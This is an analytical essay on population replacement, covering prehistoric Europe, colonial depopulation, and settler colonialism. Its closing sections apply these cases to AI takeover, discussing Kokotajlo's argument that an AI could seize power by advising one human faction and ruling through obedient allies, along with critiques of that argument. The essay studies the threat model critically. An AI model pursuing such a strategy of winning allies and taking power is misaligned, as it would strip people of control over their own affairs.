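Different parts of the genome have different histories. Men inherit the Y chromosome from their fathers, and everyone inherits mitochondrial DNA from their mothers. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so the X chromosome reflects the ancestry of women more than that of men. Geneticists can compare these parts with the rest of the genome to tell whether newcomers arrived as families or mostly as one sex. The table shows what newcomers would contribute in some simple cases.

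| Case | Male line (Y) | Female line (mitochondrial) | X chromosome | Ancestry overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families arrive and make up 90% of parents | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All fathers are newcomers and all mothers local | 100% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| All mothers are newcomers and all fathers local | 0% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| A man whose father's father's father was the only newcomer among his ancestors | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

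The wetland people resemble the third case. Olalde and colleagues tested 43 men from the early and middle farming period, and all had male lines typical of hunter-gatherers, while 50 of 71 female lines came from farmers. A man who lived around 2700 BC at Opmeer, in the same region, looks more like the last case. His male line was typical of Corded Ware migrants, but only 12 to 16 per cent of his ancestry came from them.

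A 2019 study of Iberia, also led by Olalde, found that male lines changed far more than overall ancestry after steppe ancestry arrived. *The maternal genetic make-up of the Iberian Peninsula* fits this pattern. It reports mitochondrial DNA from 213 people and finds no major turnover in female lines at the start of the Bronze Age. These findings could mean that invaders killed the men and took the women, but they are also compatible with much less violent histories.

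If newcomers' male lines grow from 10 to 99 per cent of the total in 20 generations, or about 500 years, their ratio to local lines rises 891-fold, from 1:9 to 99:1. This requires newcomers' lines to leave about 40 per cent more surviving sons per generation than local lines. Killing local men could produce this difference, but so could wealthy men having children with several women and leaving their herds to their sons, while poorer men stayed unmarried. The men who could not marry would still have noticed a difference this large, and maintaining it may have required force.

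Inequality of this kind existed before the steppe migrants arrived. Fibiger and colleagues cite the tomb of Hazleton North in England, built by earlier farmers, which held members of a five-generation family descended from one man and four women. Some groups of steppe migrants also included women. The Bell Beaker population of the lower Rhine and Meuse, for example, descended from Corded Ware migrants of both sexes.

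### Who killed whom

Prehistoric Europe was often violent. Fibiger and colleagues collected figures for 2,363 skulls from Neolithic Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, northern Spain and Sweden. Depending on the region, 7 to 17 per cent had injuries, and 0.5 to 5 per cent had unhealed injuries, most likely because the victim died. Among earlier European hunter-gatherers, about 2.3 per cent of people had known head injuries, although many of those skeletons are too damaged for a fair comparison. The true rates were higher, since many wounds leave no mark on bone.

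A fractured skull rarely shows who struck the blow. Fibiger and colleagues think most non-lethal injuries came from fights within communities and most lethal ones from fights between them. But fights between communities include fights between farming villages, and those would not help explain why farmers replaced hunter-gatherers or why people with steppe ancestry replaced farmers.

In the best-known massacres, farmers seem to have killed other farmers. These massacres took place shortly before 5000 BC, several centuries after the first farmers had settled in Central Europe. Attackers apparently wiped out whole farming settlements at Talheim and Schöneck-Kilianstädten in Germany and at Asparn/Schletz in Austria. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma* describes a group of victims at Halberstadt, also in Germany. Almost all were adult men from elsewhere, and their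 killers struck them on the back of the head. Fibiger and colleagues link the massacres to growing inequality and hostility among the farmers.

Later cases of violence also came too early for steppe migrants to be likely attackers. *Genome-wide analysis of nearly all the victims* reports that 38 people killed about 6,200 years ago at Potočani in Croatia all had similar farmer ancestry, with no trace of steppe ancestry. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* reports injuries from violence in 23 per cent of 338 people found in a rock shelter in northern Spain that was used between 3380 and 3000 BC. Steppe ancestry became widespread in Iberia only after 2500 BC.

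The grave at Koszyce, in southern Poland, is a better candidate for violence between newcomers and residents. It held an extended family of farmers, killed by blows to the head around the time that Corded Ware groups were spreading through the region. Geneticists suggested in 2019 that the killers might have been connected with that expansion, but nothing in the grave identifies them. A skeleton from Gjerrild in Denmark instead suggests violence among the newcomers. The victim belonged to the Danish branch of Corded Ware, and the arrowhead in the breastbone is of a type that culture used.

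Researchers have found no mass graves from Neolithic Britain or southern Scandinavia, although both regions had nearly complete population turnovers. Everyday violence at the recorded level would also have worked too slowly to cause them. If 5 per cent of residents died violently before having children and no newcomers did, the selection formula implies that the newcomers would need about 88 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population. At twice that rate of killing, they would still need more than 1,000 years, but the Danish change took a few centuries at most. Killing could have been the main cause only if it was much more common than the skeletons suggest. That is possible, because people whose whole community had been destroyed may have had nobody to bury them.

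Violence could also have produced some of the mixing that geneticists observe. Young women are scarce among the dead at Talheim, Asparn/Schletz and Schöneck-Kilianstädten, and Fibiger and colleagues think the attackers probably took them captive. If those women later had children, the children's DNA would look like evidence of peaceful intermarriage. Nobody knows how many of the women from farming families who joined the wetland communities did so willingly.

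### Plague and emptied land

The steppe newcomers may have encountered fewer people than their predecessors had. Radiocarbon dates suggest that populations fell across much of northern Europe between about 5,300 and 4,900 years ago, before steppe ancestry reached most of the affected regions. Plague is one suspected cause.

Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues tested 108 people from tombs in Sweden and Denmark and found the plague bacterium in 18 of them (*Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, 2024). They reconstructed a six-generation family tree from one Swedish tomb, where plague arrived three times in about 120 years. These figures probably understate the number of infections, because when researchers tested known victims of later plagues, they found plague DNA in only 37 per cent of the teeth and 6 per cent of the bones.

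But the infected people did not necessarily die of plague. The ages of the people in the Swedish tombs do not suggest a catastrophe, and survivors buried them. The bacterium also lacked a gene it needs to live in fleas, so it probably did not cause bubonic plague. Related strains circulated for more than 2,000 years in the Bronze Age without markedly reducing the population. However, the last strain to reach the family had an unusual combination of genes that might have made it more dangerous, and one branch of the family ended soon afterwards. Seersholm and colleagues conclude that plague could have contributed to the decline.

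Later work makes a deadly early plague more plausible. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* found the plague bacterium in 18 of 46 people from cemeteries in Siberia, in two phases of outbreaks four to six centuries apart. These people lived by hunting and fishing, so early plague could spread without crowded farming villages. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* found plague in only about 3 per cent of its samples, but the earliest cases were already scattered from western Russia to Lake Baikal. Plague was in Scandinavia before steppe ancestry arrived there, unlike the epidemics in the Americas after 1492, which followed European ships. It is unknown whether contact with people farther east had brought plague to Scandinavia.

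Forest also spread widely after about 5,000 years ago. Allentoft and colleagues see this, along with plague and other signs of falling population, as a hint that the farmers of Central and Northern Europe may have been badly weakened before people with steppe ancestry arrived. If so, the newcomers caused much less of the farmers' decline than the turnover figures imply. Anyone making either the conflict argument or the gradualist argument would then need to use this case carefully, because the newcomers would have moved into areas where something else had already reduced the population.

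A tomb at Bury, north of Paris, shows the same sequence without any steppe migrants. In *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026) sequenced 132 people from two periods of burial, one shortly before 3000 BC and one some time after. They found no family ties between the two groups. The later group had more than 80 per cent of its ancestry from Iberia, and simulations ruled out complete continuity with the earlier one. Forest grew back over the surrounding land between the two periods. Both populations were farmers of Anatolian descent, so a test for steppe ancestry alone would have missed the replacement.

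The earlier group at Bury seems to have been in trouble before the newcomers came. An unusually high share of its dead were young, some carried plague or louse-borne relapsing fever, and one man had three axe wounds in his skull. Seersholm and colleagues consider war, famine and disease as explanations for the young dead, but note that a rapidly growing population could leave the same pattern of ages because it has many children.

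## Killing, dispossession and disease in colonial history

Historians of the last five centuries can draw on censuses, tribute lists, newspapers, army reports and the testimony of survivors. The newcomers wrote most of these documents, and some had reason to hide what they had done, but the documents still often show who attacked whom, what people died of and who ended up with the land. Stone Age graves rarely show this. The four cases here are a hemisphere, an American state, an island colony, and a small archipelago whose invaders were not European.

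### The Americas after 1492

The population decline in the Americas is the largest of these declines and the hardest to measure. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population there fell by 90 per cent, from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600.

To get the first figure, they gathered 119 published estimates for seven regions and added up every possible combination of one estimate per region. The middle half of the totals ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million. They did not judge which estimates were better, so a poor guess counted as much as a careful reconstruction. The range reflects how much scholars disagree, and the true figure could lie outside it.

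Modern estimates of Hispaniola's population when Columbus arrived in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million. They draw on a report by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas that 4 million people had lived there. The first census of the whole island, in 1508, found 60,000 Indigenous people. The estimates therefore imply a decline of anywhere from zero to more than 99 per cent in sixteen years. The lowest estimate is hard to accept because it doesn't account for contemporary reports of deaths before the census.

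The population estimate for 1600 is no more certain. Only seven regional estimates of the survivors exist, and none covers Amazonia, so Koch and colleagues used the median of published totals for the hemisphere. If there were 14.4 million survivors, the highest figure they cite, the population would have fallen by 76 per cent.

The published figure of 54.5 million deaths in the Americas is the fall in population between 1492 and 1600, not a count of deaths. Almost everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 in any case. The fall combines early deaths with births that never happened, and nobody can separate the two across a hemisphere. Nobody has a reliable count of the killings either.

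Abandoned farmland provides some independent evidence of population collapse. Farmers in much of the Americas cleared land by burning, so a loss of farmers should have left less charcoal in the mud of nearby lakes. Koch and colleagues examined 24 charcoal records, and in half of them burning declined or reached a low point during the 1500s. They attribute six of those declines to the loss of people. A change in climate may explain some of the others. The charcoal supports a collapse in several densely settled regions, but we can't use it to work out how many people died.

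### California, 1846 to 1873

The United States seized California during its war with Mexico, and the gold rush then brought many settlers. According to a 1925 handbook cited in Wikipedia's *California genocide*, the Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in 1848 to 30,000 in 1870 and 16,000 by 1900.

In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, militias and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873. In an interview published by History News Network, he said he had used conservative estimates because he "did not want to be accused of exaggeration." Much of the killing was official policy. Blakemore, drawing on Madley's work, reports that the state spent about $1.7 million on it. North Coast Journal quotes an army order to hang every captured Indian who had ever taken part in hostilities but to spare women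 and children.

Madley's range for killings equals 8 to 13 per cent of the population decline of 120,000. The handbook attributes the decline to disease, low birth rates and starvation as well as killing. Settlers contributed to these other causes by driving people from their land, kidnapping them, taking children from their parents and forcing adults to work. Up to several thousand people starved or died from overwork.

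The population nearly halved again between 1870 and 1900, after the period that Madley studied. If killing had been the only cause of the decline, numbers should have begun to recover once it subsided. About 723,000 Native Americans live in California today, according to Newsweek, but not all of them belong to tribes native to the state, so this figure overstates how far the original population has recovered.

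### Tasmania

When 49 British colonists settled in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements, 2013) estimates 3,500, while *List of multiple killings of Aborigines in Tasmania* (Ryan) cites an estimate of 7,000. By 1835 just over 100 were living in exile on a smaller island. Ryan reports that only one family remained on the Tasmanian mainland, although others survived in a community of seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait.

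Most of the recorded violence occurred during the Black War of 1824 to 1831. The colony had grown to more than 12,000 people, and its sheep were spreading over Aboriginal hunting grounds. The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War* describes the invasion of this land as the ultimate cause of the war. Sexual violence seems to have been the more immediate trigger. Male colonists outnumbered female colonists six to one, and some frontiersmen abducted Aboriginal women and children. Colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night, and Aboriginal fighters attacked isolated huts by day. Aboriginal attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830.

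Historians broadly agree on how many colonists died in the war, but not on how many Aboriginal people did. So That We Remember's *December Fourteen* gives the reported deaths in eastern Tasmania as 219 colonists and 260 Aboriginal people, and puts the true Aboriginal toll at perhaps 600. Ryan had estimated four Aboriginal deaths for every colonist killed. The writer Keith Windschuttle claimed that two colonists were killed for every Aboriginal person, according to the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014). If about 220 colonists died, Ryan's ratio implies 880 Aboriginal deaths and Windschuttle's implies 110. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though the colony had newspapers, courts and a governor who wrote regular reports.

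One reason is that a colonist's death usually led to an official report, whereas the only people likely to write about a night attack on a camp were the attackers. Ryan later led a project to map massacres across Australia. Smithsonian Magazine's *Online Map Charts Massacres of Indigenous Australians* reports that her team included an attack only if it killed at least six relatively defenceless people and appeared in more than one source. These sources might be a newspaper item about a hunting party setting out and a settler's account, years later, of what it had done. This standard guards against false reports, but it leaves out attacks that killed fewer than six people or were described in only one source.

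Clements estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people were in the eastern half of the island in 1824. The reported killings alone would be a quarter of them, and 600 deaths would be more than half. By 1832 none were left there. The Hobart builder George Augustus Robinson travelled with Aboriginal envoys to persuade the remaining bands to surrender, and the government sent the survivors into exile.

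Much less evidence exists for the two decades before the war, when much of the decline may have happened. Clements argues that the interior had too few colonists for large-scale fighting. Introduced disease could have killed many people out of the colonists' sight, but its effect is largely unknown.

### The Chatham Islands from 1835

The Moriori, the people of the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand, shared Polynesian ancestors with the mainland Māori. In late 1835 two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, came to the islands on a European ship in two voyages, the second carrying about 430 people. Wikipedia's *Moriori genocide* gives the Moriori population at the time as 1,700.

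The Moriori of the Chatham Islands had a law against killing, which they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku, and at a council they decided to keep it. The invaders walked over the islands to claim the land, killed between a fifth and a sixth of the Moriori, and enslaved the rest. One entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, gives the number initially killed as around 300, and another, *Chatham Islands*, gives it as "over 200".

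Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, the year Moriori were released from slavery. A count in 1862 found 101 survivors. The two figures add up to 1,662, close to the whole population in 1835, so very few children born during those years can have survived. The first killings account for only 13 to 19 per cent of the recorded deaths. Captors killed some of the others later, and many more died of European diseases. Moriori also spoke of *kongenge*, a fatal despair.

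The Māori of mainland New Zealand also caught new diseases, fought wars with muskets and lost most of their land. Their population fell for most of the nineteenth century, but after a low point in the 1890s it grew to many times that size. In 1840 many of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised to protect their lands and gave them the rights of British subjects. The government often broke these promises, but Māori could still invoke them, and from 1868 they elected their own members of parliament.

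We can't conclude that legal standing saved the Māori, since they were also numerous and well armed, and British settlers could not easily have defeated all of them at once. Legal rights also depended on someone with power being willing to enforce them. On the Chatham Islands, the Moriori remained slaves for 23 years after the treaty. Their elders had petitioned the governor since the 1850s, but in 1870 a land court ruled for the Māori claimants, even though most of them had already returned to the mainland.

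### Faster than the prehistoric cases

These declines were much faster than any that archaeologists have inferred for the Neanderthals. If Neanderthal deaths had exceeded births by 0.04 per cent of the population each year, the population would have fallen to about a seventh of its original size in 5,000 years.

| Case | Fall in numbers | Years | Average fall per year | Killings, as a share of the fall |
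|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas, 1492–1600 | 90% | 108 | 2% | No reliable count |
| California, 1848–1870 | 80% | 22 | 7% | 8–13% |
| Tasmania, 1803–1835 | 97–99% | 32 | 11–12% | 4–18% |
| Eastern Tasmania, 1824–1832 | Nearly 100% | 8 | – | 26–60% |
| Chatham Islands, 1835–1862 | 94% | 27 | 10% | 13–19% |

The last column compares the killings with the total fall in population. For Tasmania, it ranges from the reported deaths to the estimate of 600 and excludes killings outside the Black War. For the Chatham Islands, it includes only the first attacks. All these figures are therefore probably too low.

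According to the conflict argument, replacement will be both long and violent. These cases support only the prediction of violence, because the collapse in California, Tasmania and the Chatham Islands took about a generation.

Direct killing was a minority of the losses in most rows, as a gradualist might point out, but in every row force came before many of the other deaths. The Moriori who died of measles in 1840, for example, were slaves, so their deaths were not part of a peaceful transition.

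### How the causes multiply

A population that loses 30 per cent of its members to an epidemic can recover in about 36 years if it then grows by 1 per cent a year. It may never recover if people have lost their fields, if their captors separate husbands from wives, or if hunger makes women less fertile. Hungry and exhausted people are also more likely to die of an infection.

Suppose that a million people suffer eight epidemics of new diseases, one every 15 years. If *m* is the share that each epidemic kills and *g* is the yearly growth rate in between, the number left after eight rounds is:

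N = 1,000,000 × [(1 − m) × (1 + g)^15]^8

| Situation | Deaths per epidemic (m) | Growth between epidemics (g) | People left after 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fed and on their own land | 20% | +1% | 554,000 |
| Deadlier epidemics, with recovery in between | 30% | +1% | 190,000 |
| No recovery in between | 30% | 0 | 58,000 |
| Displaced, with fewer births than ordinary deaths | 30% | −1% | 17,000 |
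| Displaced and hungry | 40% | −1% | 5,000 |

The values are illustrative except for the 30 per cent toll, which Koch and colleagues describe as common when a disease first reaches a population. They calculate that eight such diseases would reduce a population by about 95 per cent, which is close to the result in the third row. The population in the first row ends up more than a hundred times as large as the one in the last row, although the same number of diseases reached both on the same dates.

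Because these causes make each other deadlier, there is often no single correct way to divide the deaths between them. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, an infection alone would kill 15, hunger from the loss of the village's fields alone would kill 5, and both together kill 40. The combination causes 20 more deaths than the two would separately. A doctor might correctly list nearly all of the 40 as deaths from disease, while a historian might also correctly say that 25 of those people would have lived if nobody had taken the fields.

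### Was it lack of immunity?

The best-known explanation for the collapse in the Americas is that the inhabitants lacked immunity to smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases brought by Europeans and enslaved Africans. Most of these diseases had originally come from farm animals. People in the Americas kept few domestic animals, so fewer such diseases had developed there that could infect them or the newcomers. Historians call an outbreak among people with no previous exposure a *virgin soil epidemic*. It can infect almost everyone at once, which leaves too few healthy people to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest.

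"Lack of immunity" can mean either that people did not have a disease in childhood or that they inherited a weaker resistance to it. The ancestors of Native Americans were a small group with limited genetic diversity, and some researchers have suggested that this made epidemics worse. Koch and colleagues report that there is no evidence that it did. Europeans who had never been exposed to smallpox also died of it in large numbers. An outbreak in Iceland in 1707–1709 killed 20 to 25 per cent of the population.

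A new infection can kill a fifth of a people without any conquest, as happened in Iceland. In Japan, smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the population in 735. In the Inca lands, it reportedly killed 30 to 50 per cent in the late 1520s, before Pizarro's conquest, so colonial rule can't have caused those deaths.

Critics of the immunity, or "virgin soil", explanation accept that the germs were new and deadly. *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection of studies of North America edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, argues that war, enslavement, displacement and hunger made people more vulnerable to disease and kept their populations from recovering. It also objects that the virgin soil explanation makes the collapse look like a biological accident for which nobody was responsible.

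The two sides disagree most about what would have happened if the diseases had arrived without the colonists. Icelanders kept their farms after their epidemic, and their numbers eventually recovered. In the Americas, new epidemics kept coming for more than a century, and people often faced them while doing forced labour or living on land that was not their own. Some outbreaks after 1568 still killed 30 per cent of the remaining population. But repeated epidemics can delay recovery even without colonists. Europe took more than a century to return to its pre-Black Death population, partly because plague kept coming back.

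The timing of losses might settle the question for particular places. In coastal Peru the population initially fell by only about 10 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that first contact with new germs always caused a collapse. Local epidemics arriving in waves would explain it more easily. Explorers in the 1530s reported dense Iroquois settlements in eastern North America, which had disappeared about 20 years before the first recorded smallpox epidemic in New England. They could have been destroyed by war or by an earlier epidemic that no European was there to record.

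The Chatham Islands offer an unusually close comparison because two peoples there encountered the same diseases. Influenza and measles struck both the Māori invaders and the enslaved Moriori in 1838 and 1840, but only the Moriori nearly disappeared. The comparison is still imperfect, because the Māori had been in contact with Europeans for longer and may have acquired more immunity, and nobody seems to have recorded how many Māori died.

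Lack of immunity most convincingly explains the epidemics that spread before the colonists arrived. It explains less well why so many populations kept falling for a century. Koch and colleagues, who consider epidemics the main cause, accept that war, slavery and famine probably made them deadlier. If so, knowing that someone died of smallpox is not enough to determine whether the death was part of a violent replacement.

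### Land and labour

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argues in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settlers try to dissolve the native society and build their own in its place because they want the land. In his account, colonizers who want labour or tribute rule over the residents instead, because they need them alive. Wolfe distinguishes eliminating a native society from genocide, although he thinks it has sometimes taken that form.

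In *The Settler Complex* (2013), Wolfe explains why settlers rarely put the existing residents to work. Residents know the country and have friends nearby, so they can escape, and new diseases kill many of them. Settlers are also reluctant to depend on people with a prior claim to the land. They therefore bring in workers from elsewhere, such as convicts or slaves. Even people whom settlers called lazy in their own homeland were considered useful workers once they had been shipped away. The founder of New Orleans proposed exchanging local Native people for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean, because the Native captives could not run home from an island and the Africans would be afraid to flee into Indian country.

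Wolfe's distinction fits Tasmania best. According to Honest History's *Tasmanian Aborigines*, which summarizes Ryan's account, colonists wanted pasture for sheep whose wool went to English mills. Since they had convicts to do the work, they gained nothing from keeping Aboriginal people on the land, and they did not let them stay.

California is a less clear case because settlers wanted the land and its gold but also forced many Native people to work, a practice officials tolerated or encouraged. On the Chatham Islands, the invaders wanted both land and labour. They enslaved the Moriori, whose numbers then fell by more than 90%.

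Peru is the hardest case for the theory. The Spanish wanted Andean workers, especially for the mines, but the population of the Inca heartland fell from an estimated 9 million to about 670,000 by 1620. *Extractive Labor* (2024) compares Peru with what is now the United States to explain why colonizers killed off the workers they depended on. It argues that colonizers treated some groups as disposable and profited by using up workers' lives. If an owner expects a new supply of workers next year, working the present ones to death may be cheaper than feeding them properly.

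Wolfe names Andean mining as an exception, and part of his claim still holds. He describes what colonizers tend to aim for, and rulers can lose workers they would rather have kept. The survivors' usefulness to the Spanish also mattered in the long run. Indigenous people still make up a large part of the Andean population, whereas none were left in eastern Tasmania after eight years of war.

Wolfe's contrast with slavery in the United States suggests that being useful protects people mainly when they are expensive to replace. Slaveholders treated enslaved people as valuable property, and the enslaved population kept growing after imports officially ended in 1808. From then on, an owner could not legally replace a dead worker with someone from abroad.

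Another difficulty is that Wolfe's "elimination" includes assimilation as well as killing. Australian officials took Aboriginal children to raise them as white, and the United States used fractions of Indian ancestry to decide who counted as Indian. These policies could make a people disappear from the census while its descendants lived on. Wolfe observes that white Americans applied the opposite rule to Black people, counting anyone with one Black ancestor as Black. He suggests that if Australia had used that rule for Aboriginal ancestry, it could have become an Aboriginal nation overnight.

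This explains well why absorption is not always voluntary. But it makes Wolfe's theory harder to test, because a massacre, a forced removal and a change in the census rules all count as evidence for it. To tell whether a replacement was violent, we still have to find out which of them happened.

### The doctrine of vanishing peoples

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin predicted that within a few centuries the "civilised races" would almost certainly exterminate and replace the "savage races" throughout the world. He was not recommending it. Many of his contemporaries went further and believed that certain peoples were bound to die out once they met Europeans, whatever anyone did.

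The literary historian Patrick Brantlinger traced the belief in "dying races" through nineteenth-century writing in *Dark Vanishings* (2003). People could mourn such a race without asking who had taken its land. Brantlinger argues that the belief concealed violence and helped to excuse it. It could also be self-fulfilling, since an official who thought a people would soon be gone had little reason to spend money on food or doctors for them.

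The Tasmanians became the standard example of a supposedly doomed race. Ryan cites research suggesting that their population was growing in 1803, contrary to the European claim that 10,000 years of isolation had doomed them before any colonist landed. Clements likewise notes that historians now widely reject the idea of a doomed race. Descendants of the Bass Strait community still live as Aboriginal Tasmanians, although the British declared the Tasmanians extinct when a woman named Truganini died in 1876.

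People also mistook Tommy Solomon for the last Moriori when he died in 1933. National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports that the Moriori signed an agreement with the New Zealand government in 2020 to settle their historical claims. In both cases, observers took a person with no known ancestry from outside the group to be its last member, overlooking everyone with mixed ancestry.

Readers who take documents of the time too literally can also miss killings. Australian settlers, for example, used the word "dispersal" for massacres of Aboriginal people. Some scholars also understated the population loss because they based their estimates of numbers before contact on the first colonial censuses, which counted only the people who had survived the early epidemics and wars. Using one such estimate, from 1939, gives a fall of 29 per cent in the population of the Americas instead of 90 per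 cent.

So even if contemporaries recorded a decline as natural, a gradualist cannot count it as a peaceful replacement without first checking what happened to the people's land, whether they were free to leave, and why they had so few children. Some declines may pass this test, but none of the four cases here does.

The evidence does not support the assumption, common among Darwin's contemporaries, that the winners won because they were more intelligent. The Māori and Moriori descended from the same settlers and had lived apart for only a few centuries, but in 1835 the Māori had muskets and experience of war, while the Moriori had a law against killing. In the Americas, what helped the invaders most was infections that they did not understand and mostly could not control. In Tasmania, Aboriginal fighters with spears killed more than 200 colonists, even though colonists outnumbered them by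 about 100 to 1 at the height of the war.

A machine successor might be more intelligent than humans, and its power might come from that intelligence. But the colonial cases are poor evidence for how a more intelligent group treats a less intelligent one, because no one has shown that the groups in any of these cases differed in intelligence.

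## When a stronger group conquers and when it trades

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century wanted to rule the people who lived there, not replace them. The conquests themselves were therefore transfers of political control, although epidemics killed much of the population. The Spanish forces were so small that some writers on AI use the conquests as a model for a machine takeover. Other writers expect AIs to trade with humans, because trade usually takes fewer resources than war. To choose between these forecasts, we need to know when a stronger group fights rather than trades.

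### A few hundred soldiers and many allies

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, compares three European commanders who defeated much larger opponents.

| Commander | European soldiers | Opponent | Local help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors in the final assault | Spanish rule |
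| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Some of the Inca generals, then a puppet emperor | Spanish rule, complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Several richer states, some with more cannon | Allies from local conflicts | Portuguese control of important ports |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and tried to rule the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When the city rebelled, the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. By the final assault, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army on Cortés's side. Pizarro also seized an emperor and used his captive's authority to stay alive and give orders.

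Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world despite four handicaps:

1. It starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and power.
2. Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic skill are better than its opponents', but not by much.
3. It knows very little about the place it is invading.
4. Its members are also fighting one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

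He infers that an AI could take over without god-like technology. It might advise one group of humans, help them defeat the rest, and end up as the real ruler, with obedient humans putting down the rebels.

He thinks technology alone does not explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans had more experience with this kind of venture. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's.

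Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. People tend to back whoever they expect others to back, so each victory brings new allies for the next battle. This also helps explain how so few people could govern so many. A commenter on the talk points out that the Spanish at first left most local power structures in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

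The allies fared worse than they had hoped. Kokotajlo says that the Spanish broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region. But the Tlaxcalans did better than their neighbours. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a non-historian, they won exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms.

### Disease and civil war

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquered the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico, it struck while Cortés was gathering allies for his final assault. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African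 states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had more immunity to Old World diseases.

In response, Kokotajlo added a note to his essay limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the limit in a second note. In that note, he wrote that his original claims were correct but did not explain what in the books persuaded him.

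He had given two reasons during the exchange with Barnett. One was that if a small force beats an empire 10,000 times its size, it has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size even after disease has cut the empire's strength by 90 per cent. Barnett replied that losing most of its people and its leaders also breaks an empire's chain of command, leaves fields untended, and may leave it unable to act as one power. This seems right for the Incas, whose civil war gave Pizarro his opening and some of his allies.

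The other reason was Afonso, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. But he wanted ports, and did not try to rule the empires behind them. Empires were conquered only in the other two cases, and both of those involved epidemics. Together, the three cases show that a small force can win battles against large states and can take over a large state in turmoil, but they don't show that it can take over one that is healthy and united.

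### Choosing cases by their outcome

A catalogue of historical precedents published online in January 2026 is much broader than Kokotajlo's essay. It lists thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe and matches each with similar past events. Its examples of power imbalances include Cortés and Pizarro, the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, rats on islands, and the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India.

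A list like this can refute the claim that something never happens. The Bolsheviks, for example, are evidence against the claim that a small group could never take over a large state. But a list of successes cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Suppose historians find 20 small forces that overthrew large states. The success rate would be one in two if 40 had tried, but one in 1,000 if 20,000 had tried.

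Identifying causes from successes alone is just as hard. All three of Kokotajlo's commanders had local allies, but we can't tell how much allies mattered without knowing how many failed expeditions also had them. When a listener asked him about failures, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, but he did not know about failures elsewhere. He found Afonso by predicting a third case like the first two and then looking for one. That is a fair test of whether more successes exist, but not of how common they are.

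The catalogue includes only cases in which something went badly for the weaker side, so it tells us little about whether a transfer of power would be violent. Cases in which a stronger group left a weaker one alone, or bought what it wanted, would not qualify, but we need them to compare with the conquests. The outcomes of the listed cases also vary widely, from the British colonization of Australia, where newcomers killed and dispossessed the residents, to Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI in 2023, five days after its board had dismissed him. The catalogue is more useful for showing how groups gain power. Several of its newcomers entered by invitation, such as the Manchus, whom a Chinese general let through the Great Wall to help him against rebels.

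### Why there is usually a deal to make

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats this as the central puzzle about war. Both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever division of land or power a war would produce, and avoiding the losses from fighting.

He gives the example of two players who can split $100 if they agree on how, or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

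More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that side A would win a war. If the war would cost A *a* and B *b*, then A prefers peace as long as its share is more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace as long as A's share is less than *p* + *b*. The bargains that suit both are:

p − a < A's share < p + b

As long as war causes any losses, some bargain lies in this range. A stronger side can demand more, because *p* is higher, but its strength gives it no reason to fight. Being able to win easily therefore doesn't fully explain why Europeans attacked weaker peoples, since they could also have dictated terms without fighting.

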